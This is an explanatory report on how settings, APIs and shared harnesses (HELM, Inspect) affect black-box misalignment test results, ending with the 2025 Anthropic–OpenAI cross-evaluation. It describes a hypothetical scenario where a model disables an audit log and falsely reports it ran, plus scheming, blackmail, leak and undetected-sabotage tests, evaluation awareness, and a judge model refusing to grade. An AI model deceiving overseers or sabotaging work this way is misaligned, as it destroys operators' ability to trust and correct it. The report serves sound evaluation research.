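# Making black-box misalignment tests comparable: shared test software and disclosure of settings

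## What black-box misalignment tests measure, and the settings they depend on

A misalignment evaluation tests how often an AI model acts against the intentions of its users, its operators (the businesses that build products on it) or its developer. Such tests typically look for behavior like deception and sabotage. Developers run them on their own models, and so do government institutes, academics and independent research groups. Most of these outside groups have only black-box access. They send text to the model through the developer's application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses to reach the model, and read its replies. They cannot inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, or its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while running. A black-box evaluation is any test that works under this restriction.

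The restriction makes it hard to compare models. Each developer's API has different controls. If one group publishes a deception rate of 4% for one company's model and another group publishes 12% for a rival's, readers cannot tell from those figures alone whether the gap comes from the models or from how each group ran them.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will hide from its employer that it broke a rule, and builds a test with a common structure. The evaluator writes a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) that gives the model the job of moving a company's customer records to a new database by the end of the day and forbids it to switch off the audit log. The model also gets a command line, a folder of files and a way to send email. The evaluator has arranged the files so that the move fails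 while the log is running, which means the model cannot both finish the job and keep the rule.

The model now issues a command, reads the result, issues another, and so on, and at the end writes to its manager. The transcript is the full record of messages, commands and results. The evaluator is looking for cases where the model switches off the log and then reports that the log ran all day. This is worse than two other things the model might do, which are to stop and explain that the rule blocks the job, or to switch off the log and admit it.

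Reading hundreds of transcripts by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that scores each transcript against written criteria. If the judge model finds the false report in 3 of 50 transcripts, the published rate is 6%.

That figure measures a propensity: how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions, as opposed to whether it is able to. Almost any current model could write the false report on request. The test is about whether it does so unasked, and the answer depends on the conditions as well as on the model. Let p(m, s) be the probability that model m produces the behaviour in this scenario under settings s. The evaluator sees k bad runs out of n and reports k/n as an estimate of p. If one group tests model A under settings s₁ and another tests model B under settings s₂, the gap between their results estimates

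p(A, s₁) − p(B, s₂) = [p(A, s₁) − p(B, s₁)] + [p(B, s₁) − p(B, s₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under the same settings, which is what a reader wants to know. The second is the effect of changing the settings on model B's rate. A reader can calculate only the sum of the two from the published rates. The first bracket also depends on which settings are used, since A may look better than B under one group of settings and worse under another.

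Test conditions, even small changes of wording, can affect some behaviours much more than the choice of model does. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six business scenarios where the evidence showed a correlation but did not establish causation. When the request asked for an academic examination, the models pointed out this problem in 91.7% to 100% of answers. When it presented the same data and asked for management advice, they did so in 6.7% to 18.3%. The differences between the models under the advisory wording were not statistically significant. Of the 35 advisory answers that pointed out the problem, 34 came from the one scenario that asked how to judge the matter instead of how to proceed. Omitting a caveat is a propensity but not sabotage, and the size of this effect probably does not carry over to misalignment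 tests.

The evaluator also cannot set every condition freely, because a scenario that looks staged may lead the model to recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change what the model does. For example, a scenario may look staged if an audit log happens to block the only task that day.

### The settings that move the rate

Inference settings are everything someone chooses when running a model rather than training it. The first eight items below are inference settings. The last two concern the measurement, and they can also change a published rate.

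- Model version. Developers sell several models under similar names and replace them often. Some names are only pointers: OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A rate belongs to a version, not to a brand.
- System prompt. It sets the model's role, its rules and the pressure to finish. Without the rule about the audit log, the example above has no conflict left in it.
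- Temperature. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each one. Near 0 the model almost always takes the likeliest token. A low temperature can therefore hide a behaviour that would turn up in one run out of thirty. Two related controls, top_p and top_k, limit the choice to the likeliest candidates, and a seed fixes the random draws so that someone can repeat them.
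- Reasoning effort. Most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reasoning effort is the developer's control over how much, given as a named level or as an allowance of tokens. Whether more reasoning makes misbehaviour more or less frequent is an empirical question.
- Token limits. A cap on a single response can cut the model off in mid-thought. The token budget is the total number of tokens a model may read and write in one test run. An agent that runs out before it writes its report cannot lie in it.
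- Tools. A model with no command line cannot switch off a log.
- Scaffold. This is the software around the model under test that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Two scaffolds can offer the same tools and still differ in how they present them and in when they end the run.
- Safeguards. Developers run filters that block some requests and some answers. If a filter stops a run, the transcript may contain no misbehaviour even though the model itself declined nothing.
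- Number of runs. With 3 bad runs out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. With none out of 50, a true rate of up to about 6% remains plausible.
- Judge model. A lenient judge lowers the rate and a suspicious one raises it. Okumura used Claude Opus 4.7 both as the judge and as one of the four models on trial, then checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them. All 50 came from a single model under a single wording.

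The harness is the evaluator's own software for running tests, scoring the outputs and keeping the logs, though some papers use the word for the scaffold. One widely available harness, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, assembles a test from a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that gets an answer to each prompt from a model or a full agent, and a scorer. Harnesses also have default settings. In Inspect's introductory example of model-based scoring, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model. A harness also has to translate the evaluator's settings into each developer's format, which creates further problems.

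An evaluator who suspects that a setting matters can run a sweep, repeating one test across several values of the setting and reporting all the results. Another option is a matched-budget comparison, in which every model gets the same budget, measured in the same unit.

Default deployment means the model with the settings, prompts and safeguards that ordinary users or API customers get if they change nothing. Maximal elicitation means choosing prompts, tools and settings to bring out as much of the behaviour under study as possible.

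### How the developers' interfaces differ

In late 2026, the three leading American developers offer controls that look similar but mostly differ. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Effort* and *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Google's *Gemini thinking*, and Google Cloud's *Thinking*. Official statements on temperature are more scattered, so that row relies on the AWS page *Claude Fable 5.1*; a developer guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026); a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's forum; and a news post on Vincent Schmalbach's website that reports what Google tells developers in its migration guide.

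| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning | Five named levels, low to max; token allowances on some older models only | Up to seven named levels, none to max, plus a separate "pro" mode | Up to four named levels, minimal to high; token allowances for Gemini 2.5 on Google Cloud |
| Level if the request names none | High; medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Varies; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol | Varies; medium on Gemini 4 Argon, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
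| Can reasoning be off? | Not on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 | Not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra | Not on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Temperature | Opus 4.7 rejects any non-default value; Fable 5.1 accepts only 1.0 | Generally unavailable on reasoning models (GPT-5 series) | Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a value and ignores it |
| Reasoning text | Summary only, hidden by default on current models | Summary only, on request | Summary, on request |

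The named levels are the largest obstacle to comparison because they have no common unit, so "medium" at one company has no defined relation to "medium" at another. Token allowances do have a unit. On Google Cloud, a customer can give Gemini 2.5 Pro anything from 128 to 32,768 tokens for reasoning, although Google Cloud calls this a soft limit. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request sets a token allowance. They use an effort setting instead, which Anthropic describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Effort applies to the whole response, not only the reasoning, so Claude also makes fewer tool calls at lower levels. This matters for agent tests because a model that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to misbehave.

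The same level can mean different things even within one company. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5 and tells customers to run a new sweep. Google's two interfaces handle Gemini 2.5 Pro differently. The Gemini API lists low, medium and high levels for it, while Google Cloud returns an error if a request names a level for any model before Gemini 3.

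If a test script doesn't specify a reasoning setting, each model runs at its default, and defaults differ between models. An evaluator who ran the same script on three successive Claude models would have tested Opus 4.8 with reasoning off, Opus 5 with reasoning on at high effort, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning on at medium effort. A trend in misalignment across the three would be hard to interpret. Evaluators also can't turn reasoning off for every model, because several of the strongest don't allow it.

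Researchers used to set the temperature to 0 and treat the results as repeatable. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a study of how 19 models fail when they use tools, did this for every run, capped responses at 1,024 tokens and fixed the seed where the API allowed it. Anthropic's API has no seed parameter, so the study relied on temperature 0 alone to make the Claude runs deterministic. This was probably not enough, since Anthropic states, according to the developer guide to Opus 4.7, that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. The protocol would now fail on Opus 4.7, which rejects the setting. Google's interface accepts a seed, at least in the sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. For most current models, researchers have to accept the randomness and run the test many times.

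Caps on output work in much the same way at all three companies. The cap is a hard cutoff that counts reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer, so a model can reach it before writing anything the evaluator can read. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out with its reasoning models. Okumura's limit was 1,000, and GPT 5.5 could not accept the same parameter. If an evaluator counts a truncated or empty answer as an absence of misbehaviour, a tight cap will make models look better behaved than they are, especially those that reason longest.

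In the audit-log example, the model's reasoning would be the best available evidence on whether it wrote a falsehood knowingly or had merely lost track. None of Anthropic's display settings returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic warns that some current models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, and some customers must verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. Google returns an encrypted record of the reasoning, with a summary if the customer asks. If an outsider scores intent from such summaries, the score depends partly on how the summaries were written.

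In tests with many turns, evaluators sometimes rewrite an earlier tool result to steer the scenario, and APIs handle this edit differently. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after the edited result and the model continues without it, which changes the test condition. With Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's service, the same edit returns an error and stops the test.

### Defaults that change under the same name

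Many customers reach models through resellers, which pass requests on to the developers. One reseller, OpenRouter, changed how it handles a setting without changing the model names. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignored the general reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, and has passed it on to Anthropic since that date. A researcher who used this setting in May to vary effort from low to max would have run the same condition several times, and might have concluded that effort makes no difference to Claude's behaviour. The same script run in July would have actually varied the effort.

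Resellers also alter settings, so a setting can differ between providers even on the same date. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Opus 4.7 sets a temperature, whereas OpenRouter drops the temperature and lets the request succeed. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, has shared effort levels; for Gemini 3 models, it keeps "low" as low and converts every other level to "high". Silently dropping a setting is worse for research than returning an error, because the evaluator will report a condition that never applied.

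Even when accessed directly from the developer, the same model name can refer to services that behave differently. For some Claude models, whether an edited history produces an error depends on when the customer's account was created. Anthropic applies this rule for Opus 5.5 to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, but not to older ones, so two laboratories could send identical requests and only the one with the older account would get an answer. Default settings can also differ between a product and the API. All Things How, a how-to site, reported that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at the "xhigh" level by default from release day, while the API default was "high". Reporting that a test used the default level for Opus 4.7 is therefore ambiguous unless the report also says whether the test used Claude Code or the API.

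### What an outsider can fix, record or neither

An outside tester can fix the scenario, their own system prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of runs, the judge's identity and criteria, and the cap on output. Within one model, they can also fix the named effort level. Some of these settings are harder to hold constant than others. The judge, for example, is usually also a model behind an API, with its own defaults.

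Evaluators cannot control some other conditions but can record them: the date, the exact model name, the route to the model, the age of the account, the default effort in force, and any temperature that the developer has locked. The number of tokens the model spent on reasoning is probably the most useful entry, because it gives an amount where the effort setting gives only a label such as "medium". OpenAI and Google report this count with each response. Evaluators should check such records against the transcript where they can. For example, if a test changes the effort level partway through a conversation, the effort field in OpenAI's response still shows the original level. If a test switches Claude's reasoning on or off mid-turn, the API turns reasoning off for that request without returning an error, and the only sign is that the response contains no reasoning blocks.

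An outsider can neither control nor see some test conditions. These include the model's raw reasoning, the final text that reaches the model, the exact working of the safeguards, and any change to the service that the developer does not announce. Anthropic, for example, notes that the effort setting shapes the prompt its servers assemble, but customers do not see the assembled prompt. The only way to detect an unannounced change is to rerun an old test and see whether the rate has moved, and at the usual sample sizes this can easily miss a real change. If the audit-log test gave 3 false reports in 50 runs in the spring and 9 in 50 in the autumn, the increase would not be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

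## HELM and Inspect: what a shared harness holds fixed

If every outside group ran its tests on the same software, many settings would match without anyone negotiating them. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried this on a large scale in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). HELM mostly measures capabilities, but its developers ran into problems that misalignment testers still have. The UK AI Security Institute and several other outside testers now use a later harness, Inspect.

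### HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics

Before HELM, each developer chose which benchmarks to report for its own models. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues compiled the published results for 30 prominent models. On average, a model had results for only 17.9% of the 16 scenarios they considered central. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common in their original papers, and some models had no public results. Scores on the same dataset were not always comparable either. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, some developers reported scores after training the model on the task, while others only prompted it.

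HELM splits every test into parts that an evaluator must specify. The scenario is a use case, such as answering questions about news articles in English, with a set of inputs and reference answers. The adaptation is the procedure that gets a general-purpose model to perform the scenario, which in HELM means a prompt plus settings such as temperature. The metrics are what the evaluator measures in the output. HELM has seven kinds: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

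HELM crosses 16 scenarios with seven metrics and fills 98 of the 112 cells in the resulting grid. Readers can see which cells are empty, whereas a list of benchmark scores doesn't show what it omits. Liang and colleagues ran all 30 models, from 12 organisations, and raised the average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in commercial API fees and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open models. The missing 4% came from technical problems with particular models, such as five that could not return the probabilities some scenarios require. Differences between interfaces therefore left gaps even though HELM's main purpose was uniform coverage.

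Before HELM, EleutherAI's shared LM Evaluation Harness, often called lm-eval, offered a collection of datasets, each with a standard way of posing the task and usually a single accuracy score.

### One prompt for every model

HELM gave every model the same prompt, which consisted of an instruction where the scenario had one, up to five worked examples, and then the test question. In a typical multiple-choice test, the temperature was 0 and the model could write only one token, the letter of its answer. Liang and colleagues did not tune the wording for each model because they regarded prompts as something users write, and wanted models that respond well to plain requests rather than to special formulas.

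HELM repeated each run three times with different worked examples to see how much the choice of examples mattered. It mattered little for most models, but on one question-answering scenario OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets.

The obvious objection is that a uniform prompt favours the models it happens to suit. One of the models, T0++, got five worked examples even though its developers had designed it for prompts with none. The clearest evidence comes from HELM's own experiments on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Liang and colleagues posed the questions in three ways to Meta's OPT and to the early Anthropic model:

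| How the prompt presents the answer choices | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM (52B) |
|---|---|---|
| All choices together, as in an exam | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Each choice in a separate prompt, scored by its probability | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, adjusted for how probable the choice is on its own | 58.6% | 55.8% |

Anthropic's model is ahead by 39 points in the first row and behind by 3 in the last. If each model gets the format that suits it best, the gap is 11 points. All three comparisons are standardised in some sense, but it isn't clear which is fair. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that developers say how outsiders should evaluate their models.

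*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection on newer models, running six of them on seven benchmarks with HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives. HELM did all the scoring. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average and changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but at least one large gap disappeared. On a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, o3-mini scored 34.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.3%.

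Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. o3-mini does that without being asked, so with HELM's prompt the comparison was in effect between a model that reasoned and one that mostly didn't.

The objection is harder to answer for misalignment than for capability. An evaluator testing what a model can do has a good reason to use the prompt that produces its highest score. An evaluator measuring a propensity such as deception has no obvious choice of prompt, because the prompts that produce the highest and lowest rates are both informative about the model.

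### HELM's safety leaderboard and its status in 2026

HELM has grown well beyond its first 16 scenarios. It now includes harder benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, leaderboards for fields such as medicine and finance, and versions for models that handle images and audio, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

The part closest to misalignment is HELM Safety, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, launched with 24 models and five existing benchmarks:

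- BBQ has 58,492 questions that check whether a model relies on social stereotypes.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 plainly harmful requests.
- HarmBench has 321 requests for harmful content such as phishing emails.
- AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attempts by testers to draw out harmful answers.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only look harmful, to catch models that refuse too much.

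None of these gives the model a job, tools and an opportunity to act against its employer. "Deception" is one of HELM Safety's six risk categories, but in its HarmBench example a user asks for help deceiving someone else. A model could refuse all such requests and still lie about the audit log in the test described earlier. HELM Safety's method is therefore more useful to misalignment testers than its results.

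HELM Safety's scores have also bunched near the top. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists averages for six leading models, from 0.84 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, out of a best possible 1. HarmBench accounts for most of that spread, with scores from 0.40 to 0.98. On the other four benchmarks, every model scored at least 0.92. A separate HELM leaderboard, AIR-Bench, takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies and separates models better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists averages from 0.40 to 0.93.

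The choice of judge model matters for anyone who builds a shared misalignment test. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge for HELM Safety, it produced usable scores for only 72.8% of the most difficult set of answers, largely because it refused to grade harmful text. Dropping the unscored answers would remove some of the worst ones. HELM Safety averages the scores of two other judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

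A benchmark's name also does not fix its test conditions. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM sends each harmful request directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge. Such differences can change scores substantially. When Kaiyom and colleagues reran nine models on HarmBench prompts with one kind of automated attack added, scores fell by 25.9% on average.

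HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the code when they have time, and CRFM will add no new features and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Volunteers may still add notable models to the software, so outsiders can run HELM on current models. But CRFM warns that tests may break as developers change their APIs or retire models, and recommends checking that a test still works before relying on it.

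### How Inspect runs a task

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Petri, an automated auditor for misalignment, also runs on Inspect.

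In the audit-log test from the previous section, the dataset is a table of samples, each with an input and a target. The input here is the instruction to move the customer records by the end of the day. The target can be an ideal answer or guidance for the judge, and in this case it would describe what counts as a false report. A sample can also include files, which Inspect copies into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's commands can do no damage. An evaluator who wants ten versions of the story, with different companies and rules, writes ten samples.

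The solver produces the model's response. For a plain question, it sends the input to the model and collects the answer. For the audit-log test, it would be an agent, such as Inspect's built-in "react" agent, which runs the loop of commands and results until the model submits its final answer. The evaluator chooses the instructions and tools, and can set limits on messages, tokens, time or cost. The evaluator can also swap in another scaffold, including the model developers' own coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI).

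The next step is scoring the result, which for the audit-log test requires a judge model that Inspect calls the "grader". If an evaluator names several graders, each scores separately and the majority score is used, with ties going to the side of the model listed first. If no grader is named, each model scores its own conduct, so a comparison of three developers' models would use three different judges.

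Nothing described so far depends on who made the model. The evaluator selects the model by a short name such as "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5", and Inspect's code for that provider converts the task into a correctly formatted request. The UK AI Security Institute lists built-in support for more than 20 providers.

Inspect separates the task from generation options, its term for settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and the cap on output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration* explains that an evaluator can set these options in the task itself, in Python code, on the command line or in a file. Having several places to set them is convenient but can lead to mistakes. The Institute's *Using Models* describes how to run one model at both low and high effort in a single command, the simplest kind of sweep. If the evaluator also sets the effort to medium for the whole command,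 that value overrides the other two, and both runs use medium effort.

### The same task sent to three developers

Suppose an evaluator sends the audit-log test to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the same wording for the system prompt and instruction. The table shows what happens to temperature and reasoning effort, according to *Using Models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, which describes how Inspect translates effort levels.

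| Evaluator's setting | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Inspect drops it, with a warning | Inspect drops it, with a warning | No exception listed |
| No effort level | Runs at medium | Runs at medium | Runs at medium |
| Effort "none" | API returns an error | Reasoning stays on, at medium | Reasoning off |
| Effort "minimal" | API returns an error | Inspect sends "low" | Inspect sends "low", with a warning |
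| Effort "low", "medium" or "high" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Effort "xhigh" or "max" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Inspect sends "high" |

Inspect accepts every effort level that any provider offers, seven in all, and maps each to the nearest level available for the model being tested. This keeps a script from failing, but it can hide that two conditions are identical. An evaluator who sweeps from low to max gets five conditions on the OpenAI and Anthropic models but only three on Gemini, where high, xhigh and max are the same request. A chart of the results would show Gemini's misbehaviour levelling off at high effort, but only because the effort had stopped rising.

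The row for "none" is worse for anyone comparing models with and without reasoning, because the same setting produces an error on one model, ordinary reasoning on another and no reasoning on the third. The error does the least harm because nobody can overlook it. Inspect logs a warning for Gemini's Pro models, which also cannot stop reasoning, but the documentation mentions no such warning for Opus 5.5.

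Temperature is now of little use in this comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* notes that Anthropic's API has rejected temperature, top_p and top_k since its version of 21 October 2026, so Inspect no longer sends them to any Claude model. An evaluator therefore cannot use the current version of Inspect to repeat an old Claude test at temperature 0, even if the old model is still available. Inspect presumably still sends temperature to Gemini models, although at least one recent Gemini model ignores it.

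Older models allow a closer match. Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 take a token allowance instead of an effort level, and Inspect converts each level to the same allowance for both companies' models: 4,096 tokens for low, 10,000 for medium, 16,000 for high and 32,000 for xhigh or max. "High" therefore gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same allowance, though not necessarily the same amount of reasoning, since a model can stop before using it all.

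Even the token allowance for a given setting depends on the route. For models that need an allowance, the reseller OpenRouter calculates it as a percentage of the output cap, using 80% for "high". With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the "high" allowance would be 25,600 tokens through OpenRouter and 16,000 through Inspect's direct connection. Both Anthropic and Google have deprecated token allowances.

Some providers' interfaces have features that others lack. Claude 5 models have classifiers that can block a request. Inspect records such a block as a "content filter" stop, which lets an evaluator distinguish it from a refusal by the model. An evaluator can also set Inspect to pass blocked requests to a second Claude model. This helps to finish a benchmark, but in a misalignment test it would mix two models' behaviour in one transcript. Google lets customers adjust how strictly its filters block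 content, and Inspect applies its own default thresholds, so a Gemini run through Inspect may differ from one that calls Google directly with Google's default settings.

A harness may also have to adapt tools to the model. When a test lets the model operate a computer's screen and mouse, Inspect connects Claude models to Anthropic's own computer-use tool. On Anthropic's API, Opus 5.5 uses a newer version of this tool by default than Opus 5 does. The audit-log test avoids this problem because it needs only a command line and email.

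### What the log keeps

Inspect writes a log for every run. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the log's main parts are whether the run finished, the task, the model, the creation time, the solvers, the generation options, and every sample with its input and output. The log also records which models filled other roles, such as the grader. If the provider returns reasoning text, the log stores it in separate blocks. For some models, the usage figures include a count of reasoning tokens.

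This is much more than most published papers report. A second group can use the log of the audit-log test to check the judge's verdict on a disputed transcript and to see whether a run ended because the model finished or hit a limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* lists a single command, "export-config", that extracts the settings, which the group can then use to repeat the run. Other projects convert these logs to a common format so that readers can compare them with results from other harnesses.

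Readers may still need Inspect's conversion table to interpret the settings. If the configuration for a Gemini run gives the effort as "max", for example, Google received "high". For Gemini versions that Inspect's developers haven't yet checked, Inspect also replaces "minimal" with "low" as a precaution, and it will stop doing so once they confirm that the model accepts "minimal". An update to Inspect alone could therefore change the request that the same script sends. Anyone who publishes a rate from Inspect should give the versions of both Inspect and the model.

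### How Inspect Evals checks its tests

Inspect Evals is a companion collection of ready-made tests, which the UK AI Security Institute created with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection now has over 200 tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how its maintainers worked when it had just over 70.

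Volunteers contribute most of the tests by rewriting published benchmarks for Inspect. Each contribution needs automated tests of any custom tools and scorers. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a strong model or a person can complete the samples, since failures caused by a broken tool can be mistaken for a weakness in the model. The contributor then runs a frontier model on part of the benchmark and compares its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5% calls for an investigation. Abbas and colleagues report that these investigations are fairly common, because original papers often omit settings like the temperature or the exact endpoint.

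The 5% rule suits capability benchmarks better than misalignment tests. If 5% means percentage points, a test with a published deception rate of 6% would pass with a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 11%. The problem is worse when contributors cannot afford a full run and use a random subset, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data. In 10 runs of a test with a true rate of 6%, there is a 54% chance of seeing no deception.

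Abbas and colleagues also give a rule for how many times to repeat each question. Let σᵢ² be the variance of a model's results on question i when it answers repeatedly, and let Var(x̄) be the variance between the average scores on different questions. The number of repeats, K, should be large enough that

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

In other words, the noise left after averaging the repeats should be small compared with the real differences between questions. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, σᵢ² equals pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its rate on question i. Suppose a model taking a capability benchmark gets half the questions right 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. The average σᵢ² is 0.09 and the variance between questions is 0.16, so about 6 repeats bring the noise down to a tenth of that variance. If half the scenarios in a misalignment test have a rate of 2% and the other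 half 10%, the average σᵢ² is 0.055 and the variance between questions is 0.0016, so the same standard requires about 340 repeats. A few repeats per question can therefore be enough for a capability benchmark but too few for rare behaviours.

A shared harness runs two models on identical samples, so an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each sample and analyse the differences. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method because it usually gives narrower confidence intervals than comparing two overall averages.

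In 2025, the Inspect Evals collection had nine categories: agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal, reasoning and safeguards. None was for misalignment. The closest test that Abbas and colleagues name is AgentHarm, which they class under safeguards. It measures how harmfully agents behave but, like HarmBench, is mainly about misuse by the person giving the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute now includes "behaviour" among the subjects that Inspect Evals covers.

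Like HELM, the collection has a policy on prompts. Its maintainers do not tune prompts or scaffolds for each model, arguing that nobody could search all the possibilities. They accept that this may favour some models.

### What a shared harness equalises

Two groups that run the same Inspect task with the same judge can rule out several explanations for a difference between their results. Both groups gave their models the same story, tools and limits and scored them by the same criteria, and anyone with the logs can check this. These are probably the conditions that matter most in the audit-log test.

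Reasoning effort is the largest remaining difference, because the named levels still have no common unit. According to *Reasoning*, the level is only a maximum for GPT-5.6 models, which may not reason at all about an easy prompt, even at high effort. At the time of writing, DeepSeek's servers run V4 Pro at high effort when a request specifies low effort. A harness cannot correct for these differences, but the reasoning token counts in its log may reveal them.

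Two runs can also differ in text that the evaluator can't see. If one company's servers add a reminder to be honest to the evaluator's prompt and another's don't, the logs won't show this difference.

The harness also cannot keep the model itself from changing. Liang and colleagues recorded the time of every query in 2022 because developers might update a model without notice, and they had to assume that no model changed while HELM was running. Inspect users have a similar problem, especially if they use a name that can refer to different versions over time, such as "gemini-flash-latest". An exact version name is safer, but only while the developer keeps that version available. After that, a complete log still shows what the model did, but nobody outside the company can run the test again.

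## The 2025 exchange of tests between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety and misalignment tests on the other's public models, using its own scenarios, software and judges. Both published their results on 27 August. Although both companies had far more staff and money than most outside testers, they did not produce a like-for-like comparison.

### The models and the tests

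OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. The o3 and o4-mini models always reason before they answer and the two GPT models never do, while customers could run the Claude models with or without this reasoning. The methods matter more today than the scores because all six models are now old.

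OpenAI ran four kinds of test:

- Instruction hierarchy: does the model keep to its system prompt when a user pushes against it?
- Jailbreaking: can a user trick the model into giving forbidden help?
- Hallucination: does the model invent facts when it could admit that it doesn't know?
- Scheming: does the model break rules or sabotage work when its goals conflict, and does it lie about this afterwards?

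Only the scheming tests check whether a model acts against its operator on its own initiative. The other three are useful here because OpenAI described problems in them that would affect any misalignment test.

Anthropic concentrated on misalignment and misuse. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three methods. In the first, Claude-based agents held thousands of long simulated conversations with each model to look for many kinds of bad behaviour. Petri, the automated auditor, was developed from the same tools. The second method used hand-built fictional scenarios that gave a model a chance to blackmail someone or leak documents. In the third, an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of about 100 turns on each model. Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can sabotage a task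 without anyone noticing.

### The settings the companies disclosed

Both companies relaxed some safeguards external to the models, such as filters that would have stopped a test midway. OpenAI called this common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities. The results therefore describe the models with less protection than customers had. Outside testers with ordinary accounts cannot ask for the safeguards to be relaxed, so they might find lower rates for that reason alone if they repeated the tests.

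OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API and in most cases left reasoning on. It also ran some tests with reasoning off, labelled "no thinking", which allowed a direct comparison within one model. For OpenAI's own models, a reader has to compare o3 with GPT-4.1, which also differ in many other ways. The text of OpenAI's report does not state how many tokens Claude could spend on reasoning, what effort level o3 and o4-mini used, or what temperature any model ran at.

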